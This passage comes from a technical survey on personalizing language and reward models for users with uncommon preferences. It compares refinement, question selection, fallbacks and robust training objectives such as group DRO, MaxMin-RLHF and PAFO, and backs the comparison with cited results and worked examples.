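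For PrimeX, Xu and colleagues reused the encoder they had trained on WVS and trained only the hypernetwork on the new survey. The steered model still scored 2.4 points above the population control and 5.3 above the shuffled control. They describe the latent vector in this test as the encoder's posterior mean, moved partway toward the population average, so the transfer may have worked without refinement.

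None of the paper's tables compares the system with and without the 100 refinement steps, so their benefit is unmeasured and VISTA's gains cannot be attributed to them.

Training was also unreliable. In the search for good settings, 6 of 15 runs collapsed, even though VISTA uses Kim and Kim's swap loss. Xu and colleagues chose 32 latent dimensions because all three runs with that size succeeded. But if every run had a 60 percent chance of success, all three would still succeed 22 percent of the time.

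Personalization made the model less accurate on answers that most people share. On PrimeX, the steered model's accuracy rose by 11.2 points on minority answers (the 38 percent that differed from the most common one) and fell by 3.7 points on majority answers, for a net gain of 2.0 points. On WVS, it rose by 6.4 points on minority answers and fell by a statistically insignificant 0.3 points on majority answers. When the model wrote free text about the PrimeX topics, accuracy on majority answers fell by 2.1 points.

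Any method that departs from the most common answer, even at random, will gain accuracy on minority answers and lose it on majority ones, so the net gain is the more informative result. "Minority" and "majority" describe answers rather than people, so someone with mostly ordinary opinions can still give a few minority answers. Even after steering, the model correctly predicted only 24.4 percent of the minority answers on PrimeX.

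### Refining an adapter

Refinement can also start from LoRA matrices. Park, Kim and Moon (2026), in *PRISP*, use a hypernetwork that reads a description of the task and outputs an adapter $BA$. Everyone with the same task gets the same starting point. The system then inserts a small square matrix $C$ at each layer, so that the update becomes

$$\Delta W_u = B\,C\,A$$

$C$ starts as the identity matrix, which leaves the predicted adapter unchanged. One pass over the user's ten most recent examples then updates $B$ and $C$ while $A$ stays frozen. The short training and the frozen matrix limit how far the adapter can move from the prediction, much as a penalty would.

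With PRISP, a model with 600 million parameters scored 0.378 on average across six LaMP tasks, compared with 0.355 for per-user fitting with OPPU and 0.297 without personalization. OPPU also had 50 examples from other people, but PRISP's hypernetwork had already learned from many other tasks, so the two methods did not have equal prior information.

On film tagging, the choice of which matrices to train affected accuracy. Training both LoRA matrices gave 0.307, and training $C$ alone gave 0.209. PRISP reached 0.412.

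Park and colleagues also gave the hypernetwork less suitable task descriptions for film tagging. The resulting adapters differed in quality at first but performed about equally well after refinement. This is direct evidence that a few examples can correct a poor prediction, though the error was about the task rather than one person's taste.

### Fitting a few weights

Ten answers cannot determine thousands of adapter weights. A provider can instead learn a set of reward functions from many users and fit only their weights for each new person. Shenfeld and colleagues call their version PReF. For user $u$, it finds the weights $w$ that maximize

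$$\sum_i \log \sigma\big(w^\top d_i\big) - \frac{\beta}{2}\|w\|^2$$

where $d_i$ holds the differences between the chosen and the rejected response on each shared function. This is ordinary logistic regression with a single optimum, so the optimization cannot get stuck in a poor solution. *LoRe* also keeps its functions fixed and fits a new user's weights with the logistic loss, but without the penalty.

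PReF's penalty pulls the weights toward zero, where all responses get the same score. It therefore treats a user with very little data as having no preferences, which is a worse guess than the average user's preferences. A penalty centered on the population average, or on weights from a predictor, would keep that information.

Shenfeld and colleagues compared PReF with VPL on simulated users who each had two traits, such as preferring formal or concise responses. The comparison is useful because PReF optimizes for each user, while VPL relies on prediction.

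| Answers from a new user | PReF | VPL |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 78% |
| 10 | 83% | 80% |
| 20 | 85% | 80% |

The paper calls this score a win rate in one place and a measure of ranking accuracy in another, but higher is better in both cases. VPL did as well as PReF with five answers and did not improve between 10 and 20 answers. One would expect this from an encoder that makes poor use of additional evidence. But the two reward models also differ in form, so the growing difference between their scores is not purely an amortization gap.

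PReF learned its shared functions only from simulated users, but it also worked for 28 volunteers. After 15 comparisons, the volunteers preferred its personalized responses to ordinary GPT-4o responses 67 percent of the time (95 percent interval, 57 to 77 percent).

The method can represent a new combination of familiar tastes, but not a preference that none of the shared functions captures. More functions would allow finer distinctions but also require more data. Shenfeld and colleagues found little benefit from using more than six functions with 40 answers per user.

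How distinct the functions are also matters. Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, trained reward models with 20 small scoring functions, called experts, and a router that sets each expert's weight for a given prompt. In one version, the training objective favored using few experts per prompt and having the experts score responses differently from one another.

They then froze the experts and adapted only the router to one of seven preferences, such as humor or factual accuracy, using 50 examples. Accuracy rose by 25.8 points to 72.1 percent with distinct experts, but by only 9.6 points with conventionally trained ones. The largest gains came on preferences where the unadapted model had done worst, such as humor, where accuracy rose from about 30 to 81 percent. On the simulated users of PersonalLLM, the same adaptation gained 2.5 points with distinct experts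 and lost 0.7 with conventional ones. Fitting a few weights can therefore make predictions worse for a user if the shared functions don't combine well to represent that user's preferences.

### Asking more informative questions

If a user has supplied too little data, the system can ask for more, but random questions are often uninformative. Suppose two types of user prefer different responses in one pair out of ten. Eight random pairs will include none of these disagreements 43 percent of the time. If the pairs on which the types disagree are known, the system can ask about only those.

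PReF looks for the pair whose outcome is most uncertain. For a pair with score differences $d$, the uncertainty is proportional to

$$\sqrt{d^\top H^{-1} d}, \qquad H = \sum_i \sigma'(w^\top d_i)\, d_i d_i^\top + \beta I$$

where $\sigma'$ is the slope of the logistic function, 0.25 for a pair the model considers a coin toss. Suppose there are two shared functions, length and formality, and $\beta$ is 1. After four such pairs that differed by one unit in length only, the uncertainty is 0.71 for another pair of that kind and 1 for a pair that differs by one unit in formality. The system therefore asks about formality next. PReF needed 15 answers to selected questions to perform as well as it did with over 40 answers to random ones.

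VISTA instead selects the question whose answer should reveal most about the answers it has to predict. It stops when the best remaining question would provide less than a set fraction of the information the first one did. On WVS, it stopped after an average of 8.1 of 131 questions and kept 93.5 percent of the gain from a person's full history. On PrimeX, it used a quarter of the available questions and kept 62.5 percent of the gain. The values in WVS may be more closely related, so one answer reveals more about the rest.

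*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) models the correlations between 15 preferences, such as a wish for humor or formal definitions, for each task. The models are simple enough for exact Bayesian updates, so inference uses no encoder and has no amortization gap. Each simulated user cares about only two to four of the preferences, and the system asks five questions.

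On a scale where a generic response scores 0 and a response based on the user's complete profile scores 100, the method averaged 80.8. A baseline that asked no questions and assumed every user had the population's average preferences scored 75.5. An eight-billion-parameter language model trained by reinforcement learning to ask questions scored 68.5, and in mathematics it asked every user the same questions.

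Most of the improvement over the population average came from the correlations between preferences, which let one answer inform the estimates of the others. Choosing questions adaptively saved only about one question compared with choosing them at random. The same correlations can mislead the system about someone with an unusual combination of preferences, such as a wish for both formal definitions and jokes. Bose and colleagues did not test real users, whose answers would be less consistent.

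Errors in the model of the user also affect question selection. VISTA's stopping rule depends on the encoder's uncertainty, which can become small even when the estimate is wrong, so it may stop too early for the people whose estimates are wrong. A few random questions would provide an independent check. Xu and colleagues suggest asking more questions of people whose answers do not fit the usual patterns, but they have not tested this.

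### Weakening or withholding the adaptation

A provider that cannot improve a prediction can still limit the harm by moving it toward a safer adaptation $\bar{a}$, usually the population average:

$$a_s = \bar{a} + s\,(\hat{a}_u - \bar{a}), \qquad 0 \le s \le 1$$

With $s = 1$ the user gets the full prediction, and with $s = 0$ they get no personalization. VISTA uses $s$ in the transfer to PrimeX, with one value for everyone, chosen on a separate set of users. One could instead set $s$ for each user based on the encoder's uncertainty, but Xu and colleagues leave this to future work.

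Withholding the predicted personalization can help a user a lot if it works worse than no personalization. In the Personal-LLM audit, turning GPO off for minority users would have raised accuracy for those users by 23 points.

But the fallback favors common tastes. In the two-taste population, a user whose five answers average -1 gets a prediction of -0.03. If their taste is -1, the squared error is 0.95, and replacing the prediction with the population average of 0.9 would raise the error to 3.61. Weakening a prediction is appropriate when it goes too far or in the wrong direction, but harmful when it is already too close to the average.

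A shared adapter for the task can be a better fallback than the bare base model. Much of what Profile-to-PEFT's adapters add seems to be knowledge of the task rather than the person, which a shared adapter would keep and the base model alone would lack. If the shared adapter also does harm, the base model is safer.

A user's held-out choices can show when to withhold personalization, but small samples often mislead. Suppose a personalized model and its fallback disagree on 30 percent of pairs, and the fallback is right on two thirds of those. Personalization then lowers accuracy for this user by 10 percentage points. In a test on 16 pairs, the personalized model would still appear better 16 percent of the time and equally good 14 percent of the time. Requiring a clear advantage before switching personalization on would prevent many of these errors, but it would also deny personalization to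 some users who would benefit.

### Computation, data and privacy

The compute and memory needed for refinement depend on what the system has to differentiate through. VISTA's 100 steps differentiate only through a 0.9-million-parameter value model, not the language model. Fitting weights on shared reward functions needs only the functions' scores for the responses the user compared, which the system can compute once. Refining an adapter requires gradients through the language model, which phones often lack the memory for. Another option is a more accurate encoder that still needs only one forward pass, such as the mixture of encoders in *Recursive Inference for Variational Autoencoders* (2020). The mixture reached higher test likelihoods than semi-amortized methods, but it never checks its output against a particular user's data.

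| Correction | Work for each user | Data from the user | User it helps most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refining a latent vector | Gradient steps through a small model | Enough to contradict the prediction clearly | Rare taste that the data reveal |
| Refining an adapter | Gradient steps through the language model | About ten examples | Unusual writing that the predictor misreads |
| Fitting reward weights | Small logistic regression | About 5 to 20 choices | New combination of known tastes |
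| Selecting questions | A small update after each answer | About 5 to 15 new answers | Sparse user |
| Withholding | Almost none | Enough to detect harm | User for whom personalization does harm |

Refining an adapter may help people who write in unusual ways, because the refinement steps compute the loss on the original text and so can use features that the predictor's reading stage discarded. This is an inference, and no study has tested it on dialect writers.

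All these corrections can in principle run on the user's device, and none needs other users' raw data when it runs. Some other methods assemble a person's adapter from those of similar users, which Park and colleagues point out may leak information about those users. PRISP avoids this, but a refined adapter can still reveal the examples that shaped it. Small latent vectors can be sensitive too. On WVS, VISTA's steering vectors vary most in religious traditionalism. For unseen respondents, positions on this scale based on the steered model's answers had a correlation of 0.73 with their real positions. A provider should therefore protect the vector as carefully as the survey answers.

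Refinement is also one of the few corrections that can help a user outside the training population. For the user with taste -3 in the two-taste population, exact inference would still estimate -1 after more questions, and falling back to the population average would give 0.9. After five answers that average -3, refinement with a penalty of 1 moves the predictor's estimate from -1 to -2.67, because the loss on the user's own answers does not restrict taste to +1 or -1.

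## Training a predictor that serves more users

Correcting one user's adaptation leaves the predictor as it was, so the next person with the same taste gets the same poor prediction. To prevent this, a provider has to change the training. The usual objective is the average loss over all training users. If group $g$ makes up a share $p_g$ of them and has an average loss of $L_g(\theta)$, training minimizes

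$$\sum_g p_g L_g(\theta)$$

A provider can change the weights in this sum, the targets the predictor learns from, or the predictor itself.

### Giving rare users more weight

Reweighting multiplies each group's share by a factor $w_g$:

$$\min_\theta \sum_g w_g\, p_g L_g(\theta)$$

Weighting a group is the same as training on a population with different shares. For example, a weight of 5 on a group that makes up 5 percent of users raises its effective share to 21 percent. The table shows the results in the two-taste population for the best straight-line predictor with five answers per user.

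| Weight on the rare taste | Error, common taste | Error, rare taste | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.050 | 0.997 | 0.097 |
| 1.3 | 0.063 | 0.784 | 0.099 |
| 5 | 0.127 | 0.253 | 0.133 |
| 19 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 |

Raising the rare users' weight slightly, to 1.3, cuts their error by a fifth and hardly changes the average error, because the average is almost flat near its minimum. At a weight of 19, both groups count equally, and the common users' error more than triples.

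Zhao, Ni and colleagues tried weights of 1.1 to 1.3 on minority users' choices, with P-RLHF as the underlying model. On Personal-LLM, minority accuracy rose from 70.3 to 73.3 percent and majority accuracy from 89.3 to 90.1. On DSP, minority accuracy rose from 69.7 to 72.7 percent, but majority accuracy fell from 78.4 to 76.4. Among the weights that improved fairness, they reported the one with the best majority accuracy, so the results don't show how much a larger weight could raise minority accuracy.

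Strong weights can backfire in neural networks. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) weighted every group equally, whatever its size, in three classification tasks. This helped the worst-served group a lot in two of them. In the third, which asks whether one sentence contradicts another, equal weighting lowered accuracy both on average and for the worst group. The network fitted the rare group's training examples at the expense of the other groups.

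### Optimizing for the worst-served group

Equal weights are only a guess at what the worst-served group needs, since a small group may be easy to serve and a large one hard. Group distributionally robust optimization lets the losses determine the weights. It replaces the shares $p_g$ with any weights $q_g$ that are nonnegative and sum to one, and minimizes the loss under the least favorable choice:

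$$\min_\theta\, \max_q \sum_g q_g L_g(\theta) = \min_\theta\, \max_g L_g(\theta)$$

The two sides are equal because a weighted average of the group losses is largest when all the weight is on the group with the highest loss.

Training on the worst group alone would be unstable because a different group could become the worst after each step. Sagawa and colleagues change the weights gradually. Each round multiplies each group's weight $q_g$ by $e^{\eta L_g}$, rescales the weights to sum to one, and takes a gradient step on the weighted loss. If two groups have losses of 0.9 and 0.4 and $\eta$ is 0.1, each round raises the ratio of their weights by 5 percent. If the losses stayed the same, the ratio would be 12 times as large after 50 rounds. In the two-taste population, the weights settle at equal values, as in the last row of the table above.

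For convex losses, some set of fixed weights always gives the same solution. For neural networks there may be no such weights, and Sagawa and colleagues found robust training better than equal weighting in all three tasks:

| Task | Average loss: all / worst group | Equal weights: all / worst group | Robust: all / worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird type | 97.0 / 63.7 | 95.1 / 88.0 | 93.5 / 91.4 |
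| Hair color | 94.9 / 47.8 | 92.9 / 83.3 | 92.9 / 88.9 |
| Contradiction | 82.8 / 66.4 | 81.2 / 64.8 | 81.4 / 77.7 |

The gains from robust training required strong regularization, either a large penalty on the network's weights or early stopping. With standard settings, the hair-color networks classified almost every training example correctly, so the loss was near zero for all groups and the robust and ordinary objectives were equivalent. Both reached 41.1 percent accuracy on the worst group in the test data. With a strong penalty, robust training reached 86.7 percent and ordinary training 37.8 percent.

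A hypernetwork large enough to memorize a good adapter for every training user would have the same problem. Its worst-case training loss would be very low, but it would make errors on new users. Shu and colleagues found that larger encoders can do worse on unseen data.

One remedy is to add $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to the loss of each group, where $n_g$ is its number of training examples and $C$ is a constant. This raises the loss most for the smallest groups, so they count as worse off than they would on training loss alone. On the bird photographs, where the smallest group had 56 of 4,795 examples, this raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6 to 90.5 percent and lowered average accuracy from 96.6 to 93.7 percent.

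### Robust training without group labels

A provider seldom knows which preference group a user belongs to. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, assume only that every group makes up at least a share $\alpha$ of the population. They minimize the highest average loss under any moderate reweighting of the training data:

$$\mathcal{R}(\theta) = \max_{Q:\ D_{\chi^2}(Q\,\|\,P)\,\le\,r} \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta)], \qquad r = \Big(\frac{1}{\alpha} - 1\Big)^2$$

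$P$ is the distribution of the training data, and $Q$ is a reweighted version of it. The chi-squared divergence $D_{\chi^2}$ measures how unequal the new weights are. Restricting the data to one group multiplies the weight of a case by at most $1/\alpha$, and $r$ is large enough to allow this reweighting. The loss on every group is therefore at most $\mathcal{R}(\theta)$, so minimizing $\mathcal{R}$ limits the loss even on groups that nobody has identified.

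In practice, the method minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_P\big[\max(\ell(\theta) - \eta,\ 0)^2\big]$$

with a threshold $\eta$ that the developer tunes. Cases with a loss below $\eta$ have no influence on training. Above it, influence grows with the excess loss: with $\eta = 0.5$, a case with a loss of 1.5 counts ten times as much as one with a loss of 0.6. For personalization, $\ell$ should be a user's average loss. If it were the loss on a single choice, training would concentrate on the odd choices of otherwise ordinary users.

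The limit on a group's loss is useful if losses differ more between groups than within them. If every group contains a few cases with very high losses, $\mathcal{R}$ can be far above any group's loss, and training may mostly reduce the losses on those few cases.

### When badly served users leave

Hashimoto and colleagues also argue that training on the average loss can make inequality worse over time. People who get poor results are more likely to stop using a service, so they supply less data for the next version. If $\lambda_k^{(t)}$ is the expected number of users from group $k$ in round $t$, then

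$$\lambda_k^{(t+1)} = \lambda_k^{(t)}\,\nu\big(L_k(\theta^{(t)})\big) + b_k$$

where $\nu$ is the fraction who stay, which falls as the loss rises, and $b_k$ is the number of new users.

Suppose that each month 950 people with a common taste and 50 with a rare one join a service, while 10 percent of the first group and 40 percent of the second leave. If these rates stay constant, the groups settle at 9,500 and 125 users. The rare group then makes up 1.3 percent of users instead of 5 percent, so its errors count even less when a predictor is trained on current users. If each group's error rate equals its departure rate, the average error among current users is 10.4 percent, compared with 11.5 percent if the rare group still made up 5 percent of users. The departures therefore lower the average error without improving predictions for anyone.

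Retraining can create an accuracy gap even between groups that start out equal in size. In one simulation, a linear classifier began with two such groups and was equally accurate for both. Chance differences in accuracy then made one group slightly smaller, and retraining favored the larger one. In most runs, accuracy for the smaller group fell rapidly after about 300 rounds. With robust training, it stayed at about 80 percent.

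Hashimoto and colleagues tested autocomplete systems trained on different mixes of tweets in African American Language (AAL) and standard English. A thousand crowd workers each copied ten tweets using one of the systems, rated it, and said whether they would keep using it. The researchers then put these answers into their model of retention. For AAL tweets, robust training raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and retention from 70 to 85 percent, with a slight drop for standard English. The workers did not choose which dialect to type, and the departures were simulated, so the experiment supports the mechanism but does not show how fast a real service would lose users.

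### Worst-case training of language models

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) applies the worst-case idea to preference groups. It proves that a single reward model's parameters must differ from group $u$'s ideal parameters by at least an amount proportional to $1 - p_u$, where $p_u$ is the group's share. In the paper's example, most people prefer positive film reviews and a minority prefers concise ones. A small language model trained with a single reward model learned to write positive reviews but not concise ones.

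The method alternates between assigning each person to the reward model that best fits their choices and retraining each reward model on the choices of the people assigned to it. It then trains one language model to maximize the lowest reward across these groups. Everyone shares this model, so it is a compromise rather than a personalized model. But the sorting step doesn't require group labels, so it could supply them to other methods that do.

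In *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024) train the language model directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. They describe the group in the prompt and, much as Sagawa and colleagues do, give more weight to groups with higher accumulated losses. On survey data about global opinions, this significantly improved results for the worst-served groups. They acknowledge that the objective may be too conservative and lower average performance, and describe a compromise between average and worst-case performance.

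Later work looks for alternatives that need less computation or are more selective. *MPO* (2025) points to practical limitations of the max-min method and mixes preferences in a post-processing step. Zhao, Ni and colleagues mention P-GRPO, a 2026 method that normalizes the training signal within each group, so that a minority's rewards are not measured on the majority's scale.

The closest counterpart for methods that adapt to each user is *Task-Robust Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning* (2020). Like the method that Fallah and colleagues analyzed, it learns one starting point for all tasks, but it minimizes the highest loss after the gradient step instead of the average:

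$$\min_\theta\, \max_i\, L_i\big(\theta - \alpha \nabla \hat{L}_i(\theta)\big)$$

$\hat{L}_i$ is the loss on the task's training data and $L_i$ is the loss on its other data. In experiments, this improved results on the worst task and made the method more robust when the mix of tasks changed after training. But if every user is a task, the maximum depends on a single person.

### High loss without a rare preference

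A worst-case objective gives the most weight to users with the highest loss, whether the predictor has missed their taste or their choices are inconsistent. Suppose group A has a rare but consistent taste. Its loss is 0.5 nats per choice, and a better predictor could reduce it to 0.1. Group B chooses at random between two options, so no predictor can get its average loss below 0.69 nats. The objective then puts all its weight on group B, and training stops improving the predictions for group A.

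Hashimoto and colleagues identify an open problem with their method. It gives outliers more weight, whereas traditional robust statistics gives them less, and an attacker could create high-loss data that resemble a minority. The risk is greater without group labels, because the method then gives more weight to high losses wherever they occur. Averaging over a labeled group cancels out some of the random variation in individual users' data.

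A more suitable objective would subtract the loss that each group could reach:

$$\min_\theta\, \max_g \big[L_g(\theta) - L_g^{\min}\big]$$

The difference is 0.4 for group A and at least zero for group B, so group B no longer has priority once its predictions are close to 50 percent. If each group is a single user and $L_g^{\min}$ comes from a per-user fit, the difference is the per-user gap $\Delta_u$. None of the worst-case methods above optimizes this difference. Doing so would require reference fits for many training users, and those fits would be noisy for users with few choices.

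### Distilling specialists into one model

PAFO, proposed by Zhao, Ni and colleagues, uses reference models of this kind for whole groups. It is designed to make at least one group better off without making any group worse off (a Pareto improvement).

1. Divide the training users into a majority and one or more minority groups by their support rates.
2. Train a personalized reward model on everyone's choices. It receives an embedding of the user's ID and some of the user's past examples, and serves as the majority's specialist.
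3. Continue training copies of this model on each minority group's choices, to produce a specialist for each group.
4. For every training pair, use the specialist for that user's group to compute the margin $m_T$, the difference between the scores of the chosen and rejected responses.
5. Starting from a minority specialist, train a single student model on everyone's data to match these margins.

The student's objective combines the recorded choices with the specialists' judgments:

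$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{BT} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}\big(\sigma(m_T),\ \sigma(m_S)\big)$$

$\mathcal{L}_{BT}$ is the Bradley-Terry loss, $m_S$ is the student's margin, and the cross-entropy CE is lowest when the two probabilities agree. The second term pushes the student's margin up in proportion to $\sigma(m_T) - \sigma(m_S)$. If the specialist gives the recorded choice a probability of 80 percent and the student gives it 30, this difference is 0.5, and it falls to zero once the student reaches 80. If a user's choices are random and the specialist has learned this, its probability is near 50 percent, and the second term stops raising the student's probability there. This makes the second term less sensitive to noise than a worst-case loss, although the first term still uses the raw choices.

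The table compares PAFO with P-RLHF, on which it builds, and with two simpler corrections. Regularization adds a penalty for differences between users.

| Percentage of choices predicted | Personal-LLM, minority | Personal-LLM, majority | DSP, minority | DSP, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-RLHF | 70.3 | 89.3 | 69.7 | 78.4 |
| Regularization | 71.3 | 90.1 | 69.1 | 79.0 |
| Reweighting | 73.3 | 90.1 | 72.7 | 76.4 |
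| PAFO | 75.0 | 91.1 | 74.5 | 78.7 |
| Minority specialist | 86.7 | 74.5 | 82.7 | 49.4 |

PAFO improves on P-RLHF for both groups in both datasets. Its lead over reweighting for the Personal-LLM minority is 5 of 300 test pairs, which is well within sampling error. The evidence for PAFO over reweighting is stronger on DSP, where reweighting lowered the majority's score by two points and PAFO did not lower it.

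PAFO closes only 29 percent of the gap between P-RLHF and the specialist on Personal-LLM, and 37 percent on DSP. The specialist cannot replace the shared model because its accuracy for the majority on DSP is no better than chance.

Matching the right specialist matters for minority accuracy. When the student learned only from the majority's specialist, minority accuracy was 71.3 percent on Personal-LLM and 69.6 percent on DSP, close to the P-RLHF level. Both groups still improved when the minority was defined as 10 or 20 percent of users instead of 15 percent.

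Zhao, Ni and colleagues also argue mathematically that the student's updates come close to the ideal direction for a Pareto improvement. The proof assumes that, for every pair, the specialist is at least as confident in the recorded choice as the student is. This assumption is unlikely to hold throughout training, because even the specialists get many pairs wrong.

PAFO needs group labels during training, but not afterwards. In the experiments, the researchers knew every simulated user's preferences, so they could compute how each one would judge the other users' response pairs. Real users rarely judge the same responses, so a provider would have to estimate the groups first.

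It is also unknown whether PAFO helps a predictor that has to serve new users. PAFO's test users are also its training users, and each has an ID embedding learned from their own choices. The distillation step does not depend on these embeddings, so a provider could use it to train VPL's encoder or a hypernetwork, but no experiment has tested this.

### Learning where to start a quick fit

*One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, January 2026) describes Meta Reward Modeling, which keeps per-user fitting but makes it short. As in *LoRe*, each user has a few weights on shared reward functions. Training learns these functions and a common starting point $w_0$ for the weights. For each training user, it takes a gradient step from $w_0$ on 10 percent of their choices, then measures the loss on the other 90 percent. It adjusts $w_0$ and the functions to lower this loss, so that one step from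 $w_0$ works well. A new user's weights come from one or a few such steps on their own choices. Because everyone starts from the same $w_0$, the method avoids the errors of a network that predicts each person's starting point, but it does not use anything the system knows about the user beyond those choices.

To help users who remain hard to predict after the step, training multiplies each user's loss $L_u$ by

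$$\sigma\Big(\frac{L_u - \tau}{\gamma}\Big)$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold, by default the median loss in the batch, and $\gamma$ is 0.5. A user whose loss is 0.5 above the threshold gets a weight of 0.73, and one whose loss is 0.5 below it gets 0.27. Unlike a pure worst-case objective, this never gives one person all the weight. But the paper defines $L_u$ as a sum over a user's choices, so people who have supplied more choices may count as harder to predict than they are.

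Cai and colleagues tested the method on 1,287 PRISM users, half of whom were excluded from training. The table's first column gives the average accuracy for these new users, and the other columns cover the users with the lowest accuracy.

| Version | All new users | Worst 10% | Worst 20% | Worst 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 64.9 | 37.9 | 43.9 | 53.2 |
| Without emphasis on hard users | 64.5 | 37.2 | 43.5 | 52.7 |
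| Without the learned starting point | 63.1 | 36.1 | 41.9 | 51.4 |

Most of the benefit for the worst-served users comes from the learned starting point, which adds 1.8 points for the lowest tenth. The emphasis on hard users adds 0.7 and does not lower the average here.

The overall gain is small too. A single reward model without personal information reached 64.2 percent on the same new users, as did GPO, and VPL reached 64.0. A version of Meta Reward Modeling with newer text embeddings reached 65.2, but it can't be compared fairly with methods that used the older embeddings.

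Much of the low accuracy among the lowest-scoring tenth of users, 37.9 percent, may be due to chance. If every user had a true accuracy of 65 percent and nine test pairs, about as many as PRISM users had in the tests by Lee and colleagues, the lowest-scoring tenth would average about 37 percent through bad luck alone. The comparison between versions is still useful, because the same selection affects all of them, but it does not identify a group of users whom the method fails.

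Noise may also explain why concentrating on the hardest users did not work. In one test, each batch contained eight users, and training emphasized the hardest 10, 20 or 50 percent. The 10 percent setting gave the lowest accuracy, both overall and for the lowest-scoring tenth of users. In a batch of eight, that setting mostly favors one user, who may have a rare taste or may have made a few inconsistent choices.

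### An encoder whose weights depend on the input

None of these objectives gives a predictor the ability to compute something that it could not compute before. Pollastro and colleagues instead make the encoder more flexible. They train an ordinary encoder, freeze its weights $\phi$, and add a hypernetwork $h$ that adjusts them for each input $x$:

$$\phi(x) = \phi + h(x;\psi)$$

Here $\psi$ stands for the hypernetwork's own weights. The hypernetwork produces adjustments for one encoder block at a time, and a learned embedding specifies which block. Its outputs start near zero, so training begins from roughly the original encoder. Inference still requires no per-case optimization.

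If the hypernetwork outputs zero everywhere, the result is the original encoder, so adding the hypernetwork cannot lower the best achievable ELBO. Training may still fail to find a better solution.

On artificial data with a known decoder, adding the hypernetwork raised the ELBO and moved the encoder's mean closer to the most probable latent vector. The distance between them, measured relative to the spread of the posterior, fell from 1.44 to 0.56. The improvement did not depend on which base encoder it started from. Ten base encoders had ELBOs between -8.60 and -7.83, and with the hypernetwork all ten averaged between -6.45 and -6.35.

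The method significantly improved the test ELBO on all three image datasets. The gain on MNIST was 0.74 nats, from -79.42 to -78.68. The decoder kept training with the hypernetwork, so a better decoder may account for part of this gain.

Pollastro and colleagues did not test the approach on users or report whether the worst cases improved most. It could help personalization if the encoder is too simple to treat different kinds of users differently. It would not recover information that the reading stage has discarded, because the hypernetwork receives the same input as the encoder. Second-order pooling, by contrast, gives the predictor information that an average leaves out.

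### Reducing error or moving it between users

The two-taste population shows the difference between changing the objective and changing the predictor. The table gives the expected squared error with five answers. The flexible predictor can compute any function of a user's mean answer, and when trained on the average loss, it learns exact inference.

| Predictor | Training objective | Common taste | Rare taste | Average |
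|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | Average loss | 0.050 | 0.997 | 0.097 |
| Straight line | Worst group | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| Flexible | Average loss | 0.006 | 0.174 | 0.014 |
| Flexible | Worst group | 0.038 | 0.038 | 0.038 |

Replacing the straight-line predictor with the flexible one helps both groups under either objective, and it removes the amortization gap when the objective is the average loss. Training on the worst group's loss instead of the average loss helps the rare users and harms the common ones, whichever predictor the provider uses.

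The rare users' error under exact inference (0.174) comes from the prior and the noise in their answers. The worst-group objective reduces this error by training the predictor as if half the population had the rare taste. Choosing this objective means favoring rare users when the evidence is unclear. For example, if a user has given only one answer, and it is -1, the flexible predictor trained for the worst group outputs -0.76, although 72 percent of such users have the common taste.

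More capacity, a trainable reading stage, better pooling and more diverse training users can all reduce amortization error, and each addresses a different cause. Once a predictor has reached the limit of what it can compute, reweighting and worst-case objectives mainly reduce error for some users by increasing it for others. Before that point, they can reduce the total error, because a predictor can often learn a rare taste without becoming less accurate for other users. This may be why reweighting on Personal-LLM raised accuracy for the majority as well as the minority.

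PAFO falls between these categories. It adds no capacity, but its targets contain patterns that the predictor did not learn from the ordinary objective, and both groups gained. Meta Reward Modeling replaces prediction with a short fit, so its remaining error depends on the number of fitting steps, the shared functions and the user's data.

A provider can find out which kind of change it has made by measuring each user's gap before and after training, using the same fitted adaptations both times, and comparing users with common tastes to users with rare ones. If the gap shrinks for users with rare tastes and grows for the others, the training has shifted error from one group to the other. A larger predictor or better input is then worth trying before a stronger weight.
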